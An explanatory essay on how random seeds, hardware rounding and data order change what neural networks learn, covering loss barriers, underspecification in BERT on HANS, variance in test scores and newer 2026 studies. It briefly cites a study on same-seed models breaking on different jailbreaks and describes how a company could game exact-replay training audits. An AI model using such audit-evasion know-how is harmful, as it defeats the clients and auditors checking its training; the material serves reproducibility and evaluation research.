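To find out when training is most sensitive to small changes, Kwok and colleagues trained a network partway, copied it, and added a small amount of noise to the copy's weights. They then trained both networks to the end on the same batches with deterministic arithmetic. Without the noise, the two finished with exactly the same weights, so any difference came from the noise. They could vary both the amount of noise and when they added it.

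Their main measure is the loss barrier. It is based on mixing two trained networks, weight by weight, in every proportion from all of one to all of the other:

$$B(\theta,\theta') = \max_{0<\alpha<1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta + (1-\alpha)\theta'\big) - \alpha L(\theta) - (1-\alpha)L(\theta')\Big]$$

Here $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the two sets of weights, $L$ is the loss on the training data and $\alpha$ is the first network's share of the mixture. The last two terms give the weighted average of the two networks' losses, and the barrier is the largest amount by which the mixture's loss exceeds that average. If both networks have a loss of 0.13 and the half-and-half mixture has a loss of 1.50, the barrier is at least 1.37. In the landscape picture, the straight line between the networks then crosses a ridge. If the barrier is zero, researchers treat the two networks as lying in the same valley,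 or basin.

At the start of training, changing a single weight in an image classifier by less than the noise hardware normally adds created a barrier. When the experimenters applied the same perturbations 0.5% of the way through training, around step 125 of 25,000, the barriers were much lower. Halfway through, only perturbations about 10% of the size of the initial weights produced a barrier.

Two networks can have a barrier between them even if they behave identically, because their hidden units might only be in a different order. Kwok and colleagues therefore used a matching algorithm to line up the units of each pair, but the barriers stayed as high as before. A better algorithm might still find a match. However, pairs with higher barriers also differed more in their internal activity, so the networks probably differ in more than the order of their units.

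Raising the step size more slowly at the beginning and using a wider, shallower network each made early training less sensitive to small changes, but even both together did not remove the barriers. The Adam optimizer, a variant of which trains most language models, made it more sensitive. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on the effects of batch size and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero).

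Networks that start from pretrained weights are usually far more stable. Kwok and colleagues pretrained an image network on a dataset with 100 categories and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. When fine-tuning started from late pretraining checkpoints, perturbations as large as 1% of the initialization scale produced no measurable barrier, so the fine-tuned networks seemed to lie in the same basin. Their weights still moved apart, but the size of the perturbation hardly affected how far. The final distance was about 39 on the paper's scale after a perturbation of 0.001% and about 40 after one of 1%.

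But in some cases more pretraining made fine-tuning less stable:

- For BERT, an older kind of language model, the researchers fine-tuned checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of five language tasks, the last checkpoint had the largest barriers.
- A 1-billion-weight OLMo model showed a similar pattern when they fine-tuned it on school mathematics from checkpoints between 4 billion and 3 trillion tokens.
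- Of four image transformers, the one with an extra stage of training had barriers about ten times as high as a model of the same size without it.

Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining can fit a model so closely to its pretraining data that it becomes brittle, but they did not test this. Each fine-tuning result averages only two runs, so the pattern is fairly weak evidence. Less stable checkpoints were not always less accurate. On one of the two BERT tasks, the last checkpoint reached 91% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 84% for the first. Earlier work they cite found that ordinary training noise can send fine-tuned language models into separate basins.

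### Does the sensitivity really fade?

Summers and Dinneen's results seem to suggest the opposite. They trained networks identically for some number of epochs, then let the seeds differ. When the seeds began to differ after 50 of the 500 epochs, accuracy varied between runs almost as much as when they differed from the start. Longer delays reduced the variation only gradually.

The two experiments differed in both the kind of noise and the measure. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once, kept everything identical after that, and measured the loss barrier. Summers and Dinneen let new noise in at every remaining step and measured the spread in accuracy. Other experiments help cover the remaining combinations of noise and measure.

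| Noise | Measure | What happens when the noise starts later |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Spread in accuracy | Almost no reduction after 10% of training (Summers and Dinneen) |
| Continuous | Loss barrier | Stable after the first few epochs (earlier work cited by Kwok and colleagues) |
| One change | Disagreement on test images | The later the change, the less disagreement (Jordan) |
| One change | Loss barrier | Much lower after 0.5% of training (Kwok and colleagues) |

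In the second row, barriers disappear early even with continuous noise, which suggests that continuous noise alone doesn't explain the clash. The choice of measure seems to matter at least as much. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 varies between runs mostly because borderline images flip between right and wrong more or less independently. Two networks in the same basin can still classify these images differently, and Kwok and colleagues found that networks with no barrier between them still differed internally. Accuracy can therefore still vary between runs long after the barrier has disappeared.

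The training settings also differed, which could account for part of the gap. Summers and Dinneen used a peak step size of 0.40, which had barely begun to fall by epoch 50, and their networks then had 450 epochs left to drift apart. Kwok and colleagues used a peak step size of 0.1 and trained for about 64 epochs in total.

The most plausible interpretation is that early training largely determines which basin a network ends up in, and later noise moves it around within that basin. This is an inference, because nobody has tested all four combinations on one network. If it is right, traits that depend on the basin would be set early, while answers to borderline cases could change until near the end of training.

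Language model pretraining may not follow such a simple timetable. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) found that sensitivity is concentrated in particular windows of training. At one sensitive checkpoint, the experimenters perturbed the weights by a factor of $10^{-5}$ and continued training with and without the change. After 200 steps, the two models had similar losses, but their most likely next token differed in 35.7% of cases and their benchmark answers differed in 16.2%. The result doesn't show how different the models would have been at the end of training.

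The same researchers largely suppressed the effect by stabilizing training at chosen times, which cut the disagreement on the next token to 0.83%. The stabilization also raised the loss by 0.11 nats. They call this increase small, but it means the model gives the correct token about 10% less probability on average.

### Hardware and software compared with seeds

Summers and Dinneen used one type of GPU. *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) compared several types, along with Google's TPU, a chip designed to compute deterministically. The study measured the effects of seed-controlled randomness and of hardware and software noise separately. For a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, pairs of runs disagreed on 14.89% of images with only the seed-controlled randomness, and on 14.68% with only the hardware and software noise. Average accuracy was about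 76.6% in both cases.

Among the GPUs, the V100, which had the most cores, produced the largest differences from hardware noise. This may be because more parallel work allows more orders of addition, but a comparison of a few chips can't establish that. On the TPU, runs with the same seed and data order were identical.

Even on a TPU, the order of the data affects training. In one experiment, every batch contained all 50,000 training images, and only their order within the batch varied. That order would not matter in exact arithmetic, but the trained networks still disagreed on some test images, so rounding alone must have caused the differences.

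Zhuang and colleagues also argue that noise affects underrepresented groups more. They trained a network on photographs of celebrities and measured how much its results varied between runs for different groups. Compared with the variation across all the photographs, accuracy varied 3.3 times as much for older people, and the rate of missed positive cases varied 4.6 times as much for men.

Some of this variation is expected in small groups. Men made up only 1,387 of the 24,267 positive training examples. If the test set had similar proportions and errors were independent, the miss rate for men would vary about √(24,267/1,387), or 4.2, times as much as the overall rate, which is close to the reported 4.6. For older people, the same calculation gives about 2.1, well below the reported 3.3. Even so, a stable overall score can hide large changes in how well a model works for a small group.

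### Physical accidents in large runs

Physical accidents probably affect the weights in a large training run most often through small delays in atomic adds, which change the rounding. When Shanmugavelu and colleagues repeatedly summed a million numbers using only atomic adds, the rounding errors did not follow a bell curve. The researchers could not explain why, because Nvidia does not publish how its GPUs schedule their work.

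If large language models are as sensitive as the small networks above, one such delay early in pretraining could lead to a different final model. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the weights of a 1-billion-parameter model already differed between same-seed pretraining runs after the first step.

Machines also fail during runs that last weeks, and the operators then resume from a checkpoint. If they replace a failed GPU with another type, or resume with a different number of GPUs, the software may group its sums differently. The checkpoint must include the running averages of past gradients that the optimizer uses to set the size of each step, as well as the weights. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* found that disturbing these averages mattered as much as disturbing the weights.

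Silent data corruption is a rarer accident, in which a defective chip returns a wrong result without an error message. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) says the cause is usually a hidden defect that shows up only under certain conditions or after long use. The researchers found that corruption could leave the pretraining loss almost unchanged while the weights drifted toward a different solution. This drift alone doesn't show that the corruption did harm, because ordinary rounding can also produce different weights with a similar loss.

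Other faults are clearly harmful. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults caused brief spikes in the loss. Others spread invalid numbers through the network or permanently changed the weights. The researchers watched for suspicious updates and recomputed the latest training step when one appeared, which worked in their tests.

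The location of a fault also matters. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that the most damaging faults during text processing were in the calculation of how strongly each token attends to the others. These faults persistently changed the course of training. In the gradient computation, the size of the gradients mattered more than the location of the fault. Protecting the vulnerable parts kept training close to a fault-free run and increased the running time by between 1.65% and 6.76%.

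### Repeating a run exactly

Reproducing a training run bit for bit requires fixed seeds, deterministic routines, the same software and normally the same type and number of chips. Any restart must also restore the full state of the optimizer and the random number generators. A hardware fault can still change the result, but deterministic training makes faults easier to find. If a repeated step gives a different result, something has gone wrong, whereas small differences are normal with ordinary software.

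The slowdown from deterministic routines depends heavily on the hardware and the network. Zhuang and colleagues found that these routines barely changed one network's running time but roughly doubled another's. In the worst case, a network with large filters on an old GPU took about 7.5 times as long. The slowdown was smaller on newer GPUs. Those tests used single machines, but the example of DeepSeek-V4 suggests that the slowdown can now be small even at large scale.

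Exact repetition also lets an auditor check someone else's training. Srivastava and colleagues consider a client who pays a company to train a model and wants proof that the company used the agreed data and settings. The auditor repeats the run, and both the auditor and the company store short digital fingerprints of the weights at regular checkpoints. If the final fingerprints differ, they compare the fingerprints at the halfway point, then at the midpoint of whichever half contains the first mismatch, and so on. With 1,000 checkpoints, they need about ten comparisons to find where the runs first differ.

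This only works if an honest auditor gets exactly the same weights, even on a different type of GPU. Computing at high precision and then rounding removes most differences, but not all. For example, if both results are rounded to one decimal place, 0.2499 on one GPU becomes 0.2, while 0.2501 on another becomes 0.3. The company therefore records which way it rounded values close to a rounding boundary, and the auditor copies those decisions.

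In their tests, the auditor had to correct only 20 to 25 values per training step. But the company can't know in advance which values will need correcting, so it has to record far more. For an image network with 23 million weights, the compressed records took up more than 90 megabytes per step, or about 7 terabytes over the whole run. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long. The researchers have not yet adapted the method to training spread across many machines, which large language models require.

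A dishonest company that knew the auditor's GPU could exploit the rounding records. If it found $n$ doubtful cases, it could in principle choose among $2^n$ models and deliver the one it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues consider this a minor risk. They found that changing the type of GPU moved the weights and outputs much less than reordering the data did, so a client who would accept any random data order should accept these models too. Summers and Dinneen's results weaken that argument, because hardware noise changed as many predictions in their networks as a new data order did. A company that can choose its own seed could more easily train several models and deliver the one it prefers, and an auditor who replayed that run exactly would find nothing wrong.

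## Equal test scores, different behavior on unfamiliar inputs

Most of the experiments so far compared runs on test examples from the same source as the training data. On these in-distribution inputs, runs with different seeds usually reach almost the same average score, but they can differ much more on unfamiliar inputs. The best-known demonstration uses BERT, a language model Google released in 2018 that is tiny by current standards.

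### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the same pretrained BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model predicts whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The runs differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

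All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on 9,815 new MNLI examples, and pairs of models gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. All 100 got 6,526 of the examples right, and all 100 got 526 wrong.

The researchers then tested the models on HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts. One pair is:

- The doctor visited the lawyer.
- The lawyer visited the doctor.

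The first sentence doesn't imply the second, but every word of the second appears in the first. In MNLI, this kind of overlap is a good sign of implication. "Finally she turned back to him", for example, implies "She turned to him". A model can therefore do well on MNLI by answering "yes" whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. This shortcut ignores word order, so it gives the wrong answer about the doctor and the lawyer.

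On pairs with the subject and object swapped, the 100 models scored between 0% and 66.2%, with an average of 19%. Guessing would score 50%, because HANS has only two possible answers. Most models therefore followed the shortcut most of the time, and the best model did only modestly better than guessing.

Accuracy varied too much between runs for errors on different sentences to have been independent. Independent errors would give a standard deviation of at most about 4 points, even on a test of only 100 sentences, but the actual figure was 17 points. A model that got one swapped pair right must have been more likely to get others right, as one would expect if the runs differed in how heavily they relied on the shortcut.

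The seed did not affect every kind of sentence, however. For all the pairs below, the correct answer is that the first sentence doesn't imply the second:

| First sentence | Second sentence | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor visited the lawyer. | The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| The tourist by the manager saw the artists. | The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
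| The student was stopped by the doctor. | The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

All 100 models failed on passive sentences like the one in the last row, so the training set-up seems to have determined that failure. How the models handled the first two kinds of sentence depended largely on chance.

### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) attributes results like these to underspecification, which means that one training set-up can produce many models with equally good test scores. These models may follow different rules. If the rules give the same outputs on all the training and test data, neither training nor testing can distinguish them, and details such as the seed determine which rule a run learns.

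*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives the example of photographs in which birds appear in natural settings and cars in cities. A network can label these photographs correctly by recognizing either the object or the background. The two rules give different answers for a bird in a city street, but developers cannot tell which rule the network uses from its scores on the original kind of photograph. They need further information, such as test photographs without the usual pairing of object and background, or knowledge of which features should matter.

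The same problem can arise in a model with only two adjustable numbers. D'Amour and colleagues consider a standard model of an epidemic in which $\beta$ is the rate of transmission and $D$ the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow approximately as

$$I(t) \approx I(0)\, e^{(\beta - 1/D)t}$$

Early case counts therefore determine only the difference $\beta - 1/D$. A difference of 0.2 per day, for example, fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 10$ and $\beta = 1.2$ with $D = 1$ equally well. Under the first pair of values, about 30% of the population is predicted to be infectious at the peak, compared with about 1.5% under the second. When the researchers fitted the model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ they started from.

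Some failures on unfamiliar inputs have causes other than underspecification. In one set of medical photographs, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions they considered cancerous. The marks carried real information about the diagnosis, so the most accurate model for those photographs had to use them. This kind of failure should appear in every run. If underspecification is the cause, identical set-ups should produce models with different defects. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences in several applications.

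In an image recognition experiment, the researchers trained 50 copies of a standard network on ImageNet, changing only the seed. Accuracy averaged 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated versions of the same images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A much larger network, pretrained on about 300 million images and then fine-tuned 30 times, was more accurate, but its accuracy also varied more on altered images. The standard deviation was 0.1 points on ordinary images and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast. Accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted which copies would do best on the altered ones.

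Another application was closer to what people might call a model's values. The researchers pretrained a large version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. They then compared each model's rating for a pair such as "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking" with its rating for the same pair with "a man" in place of "a woman". A model that doesn't link a profession to gender should give both pairs the same rating.

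In each of the 100 models, the difference in ratings correlated with the actual share of women in each profession in the United States, but the correlation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, even though all the models were about equally good at the task itself. More accurate models did not have clearly stronger or weaker gender associations, so a developer could not have used the ordinary test score to find the less stereotyped models. In a second task, working out whom a pronoun refers to, the strength of the association also depended on which of the five pretraining runs a model came from.

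### A small shift that hurts only one of two equal networks

D'Amour and colleagues also prove that underspecification occurs in a simple kind of network, called a random-feature model:

$$f_W(x) = \theta^{\mathsf T}\sigma(Wx)$$

The input $x$ is a list of numbers. The network multiplies it by a matrix $W$ of random weights, applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$, and combines the results using the weights $\theta$. Training adjusts only $\theta$, so the random draw of $W$ plays the role of the seed. If the network has more units than there are training examples, many choices of $\theta$ fit the examples perfectly, and training picks the smallest.

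Suppose two networks have independent random matrices and train on the same data. As the input dimension, dataset size and network size grow large in fixed proportion, the networks' errors on new in-distribution inputs become indistinguishable, but their predictions differ almost as much as two functions with that level of error can.

The researchers then add the same vector $x_0$, much smaller than the inputs themselves, to every test input. They choose $x_0$ to increase the first network's error as much as possible. It can roughly triple that error but barely changes the second network's. Each network is vulnerable to shifts in a direction that depends on its random weights. Simulations with 80-dimensional inputs agreed with the theory.

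The proof shows that networks with equal test error can behave differently after a shift. It doesn't show how often the difference matters in practice, because constructing the shift requires knowing $W_0$. Ordinary shifts, such as a new camera or a new group of users, aren't designed to exploit the weaknesses of one particular run, but an attacker with access to a model's weights could design one that does.

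### Different shortcuts in different basins

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, measured the loss barrier, the rise in loss along the straight line between two networks' weights, for every pair of the 100 BERTs. They used the largest barrier on any stretch of the line. The models fell into two groups, with low barriers within each group and higher barriers between the groups.

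The 12 models in the smaller group averaged 9.6% on the HANS pairs where word overlap is misleading, and none scored above about 16%. The other 88 models averaged 30.1%. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group treats a sentence as an unordered collection of words, while the larger group uses the sentence's grammatical structure.

The models in the larger group used grammar but were still unreliable, because they tended to adopt a grammatical shortcut, often assuming that a sentence implies every complete clause inside it. By that rule, "If the artist slept, the actor ran" implies "The artist slept".

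Judging from the averages and spreads within the two groups, a model's basin accounts for only about 30% of the variance in scores on the misleading pairs. The rest is variation within the basins, mostly the larger one.

The researchers used a similar task, recognizing duplicate questions, to test whether more training would move models out of the worse basin. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted toward the larger group, but those well inside either group moved further in. This fits the idea that early training largely determines which basin a model ends up in.

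There are several reasons not to generalize too far from these two basins:

- The two groups did not have exactly equal scores on MNLI. The larger averaged 84.4% and the smaller 83.9%. Given how often the models agreed, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points, so the gap is probably real. The 12 models may be slightly worse in general as well as different in their rule.
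- RoBERTa, a model with the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, did better on the misleading pairs and did not form clear groups.
- Training the small classifier first, before adjusting the rest of BERT, greatly reduced the barriers. The split therefore depends on the fine-tuning method as well as on the data.

In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) tested where in the network the two kinds of model diverge by joining the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. They used the ten best and ten worst of the 100 BERTs on the misleading pairs. Joining a good model to a bad one barely reduced accuracy on MNLI when the switch came in the first three quarters of the network. Switching later reduced accuracy significantly, whereas joining two models of the same kind still worked.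 The runs seem to have learned much the same general features but used them differently in the last few layers.

### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

The BERT results might suggest that some seeds produce better models. Jordan tested this with the 60,000 image classifiers from the first section. The best run's accuracy on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images was 1.4 percentage points higher than the worst run's. He split the test images in half and checked whether the runs that did well on one half also did well on the other.

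The run with the highest score on the first half of the test set was no better than average on the second half, and the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second. Training many copies and keeping the one with the highest test score would have gained almost nothing on new images.

The reason is that a test set is finite. Even if all runs are equally good overall, some will happen to get more of these particular images right. Jordan separates this luck from real differences in quality. If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong and $n$ is the number of images, then approximately

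$$\text{variance on the test set} \;\approx\; \text{true variance} \;+\; \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)$$

The true variance measures how much accuracy would vary between runs on unlimited images from the same source. The last term is the variance that independent errors would produce. An image adds the most to this term when half the runs get it wrong, and nothing when every run gets it right.

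The CIFAR-10 classifiers' test scores had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, and independent errors alone would give 0.145. Subtracting the variances leaves a true standard deviation of about $\sqrt{0.149^2 - 0.145^2}$, or roughly 0.03 points. Chance accounted for about 95% of the variance in test scores.

For tasks with two possible answers, Jordan derives a simpler rule. If the runs are calibrated in the sense described earlier, the variance due to luck is approximately the error rate divided by $2n$. With an error rate of 10% on 1,000 questions, scores will have a standard deviation of about 0.7 points even if every run is equally good.

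Real differences do appear when training is too short. After only 4 passes through the data instead of 64, the true standard deviation was 0.52 points. They also appear when fine-tuning is unstable. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases:

| Model | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | True standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.80 | 0.21 |
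| BERT-large | 2.24 | 2.08 |

Most of the spread in accuracy between BERT-base runs was luck. Nearly all of the spread between BERT-large runs came from real differences between the models, and their accuracy could differ by more than 15 points. Training several copies and keeping the best therefore makes sense for BERT-large, but much less so for BERT-base. Earlier work that Jordan cites suggests that BERT-large's instability is avoidable, for example by raising the learning rate gradually at the start and training for longer at a lower rate.

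### Why both results can be true

Jordan found almost no real differences between runs, while McCoy and colleagues found very large ones. The two results are compatible because they concern different inputs. Training and testing on MNLI reward a high average score on MNLI sentences, which every run achieves. They place little constraint on the answers to sentences that rarely occur in MNLI, so runs with similar scores can answer those sentences differently.

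Jordan proved that the true variance in accuracy between runs equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly chosen test examples. If a run that fails on one example is no more likely to fail on another, the covariances are close to zero and every run has about the same accuracy. On the swapped sentences, a single rule affects the answer to every example, so a run that fails on one tends to fail on the others. In a general test like MNLI, such sentences are too rare to affect the average covariance much.

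Jordan's own experiments with unfamiliar images point the same way. He trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet and estimated their true standard deviation on five sets of images:

| Test images | True standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet's own test images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new set meant to match the original | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet, with objects in unusual settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, a shifted set with many sketch-like images | 0.181 |
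| ImageNet-Sketch, a set of sketches | 0.257 |

Real differences between runs were several times as large on the three unfamiliar sets. D'Amour and colleagues found the same contrast with their 50 networks. Independent errors could explain the variation in accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, but not on ObjectNet.

The largest figure in the table is only about a quarter of a point, compared with 17 points for BERT on swapped sentences. This is probably partly because every swapped sentence works against the same shortcut, whereas a set of sketches tests many features at once, so a run's strengths and weaknesses can cancel out. Unfamiliar inputs therefore don't always produce large differences between runs. The differences should be largest when many inputs depend on one choice that the training data left open.

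No seed seems to be generally "good" for unfamiliar inputs, either. Networks that did better than others on ImageNet-Sketch did no better on ObjectNet. In the language experiments of D'Amour and colleagues, results on tests for different weaknesses were mostly only weakly related. A run chosen because it avoids one shortcut may therefore still rely on another.

The same reasoning could apply to a model's values. Suppose that in all the examples that teach a model to refuse, the dangerous requests are also rude. One run might learn to refuse dangerous requests and another to refuse rude ones. Both would pass a test built from similar examples, but only the first would refuse a polite request for help with a poison. The BERT and ImageNet experiments do not test whether this happens, but they suggest that a safety test made up of familiar requests could miss it, even if the test were large.

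### Evidence from newer models

The experiments above mostly used small models from 2020 or earlier, but several papers from 2026 report similar patterns, in some cases with much larger models.

Chance differences in test scores can still mislead developers. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on four amounts of data, once each with the same seed. The error rate fell from 4.9% to 3.5%, which looked like a benefit of more data. Across three new seeds, the average error rate was about 4% for every amount, and the best amount differed between seeds. All nine new runs on the three larger amounts got 18 particular test items wrong, so the hard items were mostly the same across runs.

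In other cases, the differences between runs are too large to be luck. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing only the seed moved a fine-tuned model's score by about twice the 3.4-point margin of error for a 1,000-question benchmark. Independent errors can't produce that much variation between runs, so some runs must really have been better than others.

Training a model to avoid the shortcut does not necessarily make its HANS score consistent across seeds. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding shortcuts in a text classifier and training it to avoid them. Applied to BERT-base, the method raised the average score on the misleading pairs well above that of ordinary training. But the three seeds scored 50.9%, 74.7% and 37.4%, while accuracy on MNLI stayed close to 84%.

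The clearest modern parallel is in speech recognition. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) adapted Granite-Speech, a system built on a 2-billion-weight language model, six times on the same 460 hours of recorded audiobooks, changing only the seed. Every run started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only dropout and the order of the data.

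On new audiobook recordings, the share of words that the system got wrong differed by 0.04 percentage points between the best and worst seeds. On Common Voice, a collection of recordings from volunteers, it differed by 8.57 points, and the seed with the best audiobook score had the worst score. Across three seeds of a version with four times as many weights, the differences were 0.06 points on the audiobooks and 2.66 points on Common Voice.

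The seed also affected the system's accuracy for different groups. In another collection of recordings, the error rate for Black speakers, the highest of any group, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. The usual margin of error, which accounts only for the choice of test recordings, was 1.76 points wide.

Ginjala and colleagues checked whether a small test set could explain such differences. They enlarged a test of speakers with different accents from 2,333 recordings to 8,998. This made the margin of error nine times narrower, but the variation between seeds hardly changed, as expected if the runs really differed. Most of the variation also remained when they turned off dropout, which makes the order of the data the most likely main cause, although they did not rule out hardware noise. Adapting the system on a larger and more varied set of recordings reduced the effect of the seed but did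 not eliminate it.

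## How data and model size change the odds of each outcome

The 100 BERTs split 88 to 12 between two basins. Another 100 would probably split in a similar ratio, though nobody could predict which basin a given run would end in. We can therefore think of a training set-up as fixing the probability of each outcome, and of each run as one draw with those probabilities, whatever its seed. Changing the data or the model size changes the probabilities.

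Suppose that 70% of runs learn rule A and 30% learn rule B, and that a test contains only questions that A gets right and B gets wrong. Each run scores either 100% or 0%, and the average is 70%. Statisticians call this pattern of two separate clusters bimodal. Someone who trains only one model has no evidence that the other rule was possible, and the chance that three runs all learn the same rule is $0.7^3 + 0.3^3$, or about 37%. It takes nine runs to have a 95% chance of seeing rule B at least once, and it would take 59 if only 5% of runs learned it.

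*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports how often a network with about 12,000 weights learned to give the last digit of sums such as 3 × 4 + 5 × 6 when trained on different amounts of data. A run counted as a success if it got at least 70% of unseen sums right. When the training data covered about 8% of all possible sums, none of ten runs succeeded. Four of ten succeeded at 20%, and all ten succeeded at 30%.

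Ootani also compared 300 pairs of runs that had the same seed but used different numbers of processor threads, which changes only the order of additions and so how the sums are rounded. The outcome differed in 49 pairs, but the overall success rate did not detectably change. Rounding therefore affected which runs succeeded, but the success rate depended largely on the data. Early results from single seeds had suggested that the number of threads controlled whether the network learned.

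### Two rules for forming a question

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, changed the training data systematically and trained 50 runs on each version. They used small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, and a vocabulary of only 72 words. One task was to turn a statement into a question:

- My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait.
- Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?

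A model can get this right by moving the first auxiliary verb ("does", "do", "doesn't") to the front, which the researchers call the linear rule. It can also find the auxiliary of the main clause and move that one, which is the hierarchical rule and the correct one in English. Every question in the training data fits both rules. They give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

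- Linear rule: Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?
- Hierarchical rule: Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?

Every run reached 100% accuracy on new questions of the familiar kind. On sentences like the second one, a model that always follows the hierarchical rule scores 100%, and one that always follows the linear rule scores 0%.

Half of the training data consisted of statements that the model only had to repeat, and these statements, rather than the questions, determined which rule it learned. In some of them, a clause interrupts the main sentence, as "who doesn't sing" does above. Linguists call this center embedding. In the others, any extra clause comes at the end. Qin and colleagues varied the mix of these two kinds of statement and left the questions unchanged.

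| Share of repeated statements with an interrupting clause | Rule the runs apply to unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|
| 100% | Mostly hierarchical |
| 99% | Hierarchical noticeably less often |
| 90% | Hierarchical in some stable runs, linear in others |
| 1% | Linear in all runs |
| 0% | Neither (about 25% accuracy, roughly the level of guessing) |

This is probably because the two kinds of statement favor different ways of predicting the next word. When extra clauses come at the end, each verb directly follows its subject, so a model can usually predict the verb from the words next to it. A clause between the subject and verb can be any length, so the model has to track which verb belongs to which noun. Once it does that for statements it repeats, it can use the same structure to form questions.

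The data can therefore change the odds of each outcome even when no example directly addresses the choice between them. Replacing only 1% of the repeated statements made the hierarchical rule noticeably less common, and a developer who checked only the question examples would have found no difference.

### Runs that never settle

Some runs did not commit to either rule. Their accuracy on the unfamiliar questions swung widely during training, while their accuracy on familiar ones stayed constant. To measure this, Qin and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 2,000 steps and averaged the size of the change from one to the next:

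$$\text{TV} = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\left|\text{Acc}_t - \text{Acc}_{t-1}\right|$$

Here $\text{Acc}_t$ is the accuracy at checkpoint $t$ and $T$ is the set of checkpoints. Total variation is about 0.007 for a run that rises once from 0% to 100% over 150 checkpoints, and 0.6 for a run that jumps between 20% and 80% at every checkpoint.

In every mixture of the two kinds of statement, stable runs ended at 100% or 0%. The less stable a run was, the less consistently it followed either rule. Mixtures with a substantial share of both kinds produced unstable runs more often, and the two clusters were clear only after the researchers excluded those runs. The rule an unstable run appears to follow at the end depends partly on when training stops. Lowering the learning rate over time did not stabilize all of these runs.

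The variety of the sentences mattered as well as their type. Qin and colleagues held the number of statements with interrupting clauses at 50,000 and varied how many grammatical structures they contained. With fewer than five structures, training was stable but the models memorized, applying the hierarchical rule to structures they had seen and doing no better than chance on very different ones. With between 5 and 20, training was often unstable. With 50 or more, models reliably learned the hierarchical rule. The same three stages appeared when the data favored the linear rule, so more variety seems to make models learn a general rule without determining which one.

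These experiments also complicate the idea that early training decides the outcome. On the original version of the dataset, all the runs followed the linear rule when the training loss leveled off. Some of them later moved toward the hierarchical rule, at different times and often with large swings. Earlier differences in the weights may have determined which runs would move, but tests of behavior when the loss leveled off would have shown no difference between them.

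Data order alone may produce such a split. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) describes fine-tuning CLIP image models to judge whether two shapes are the same. Only the batches differed between runs. For the two best combinations of model and data, one or two of the five seeds did much worse than the rest on all three sets of unfamiliar images. Five seeds are too few to establish that the results are bimodal.

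### Gradual odds and sudden jumps

Researchers usually train one model of each size, and on some tasks performance seems to jump at a particular size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* that such jumps can come from a gradual change in the odds of each outcome. They trained small transformers, using 200 seeds for each model size, to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then tested them on 40-digit numbers.

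All the smallest models failed on the longer numbers. When the models reached three layers, or two attention heads (the components that select which earlier tokens to use) per layer, a separate cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly. After that, the share of successful runs rose gradually with size. Suppose it rises from 40% at one size to 60% at the next. The most common result changes from failure to success, and comparing one run at each size may well show a large jump, but the probability of success has risen by only 20 percentage points.

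Larger models do not always succeed more often. Another experiment trained models to count through sequences of up to 30 numbers and tested them on sequences of 60, using 250 seeds per model size. Over part of the range of widths, fewer runs succeeded as width increased. This lowered average performance and hid the continued improvement among successful runs.

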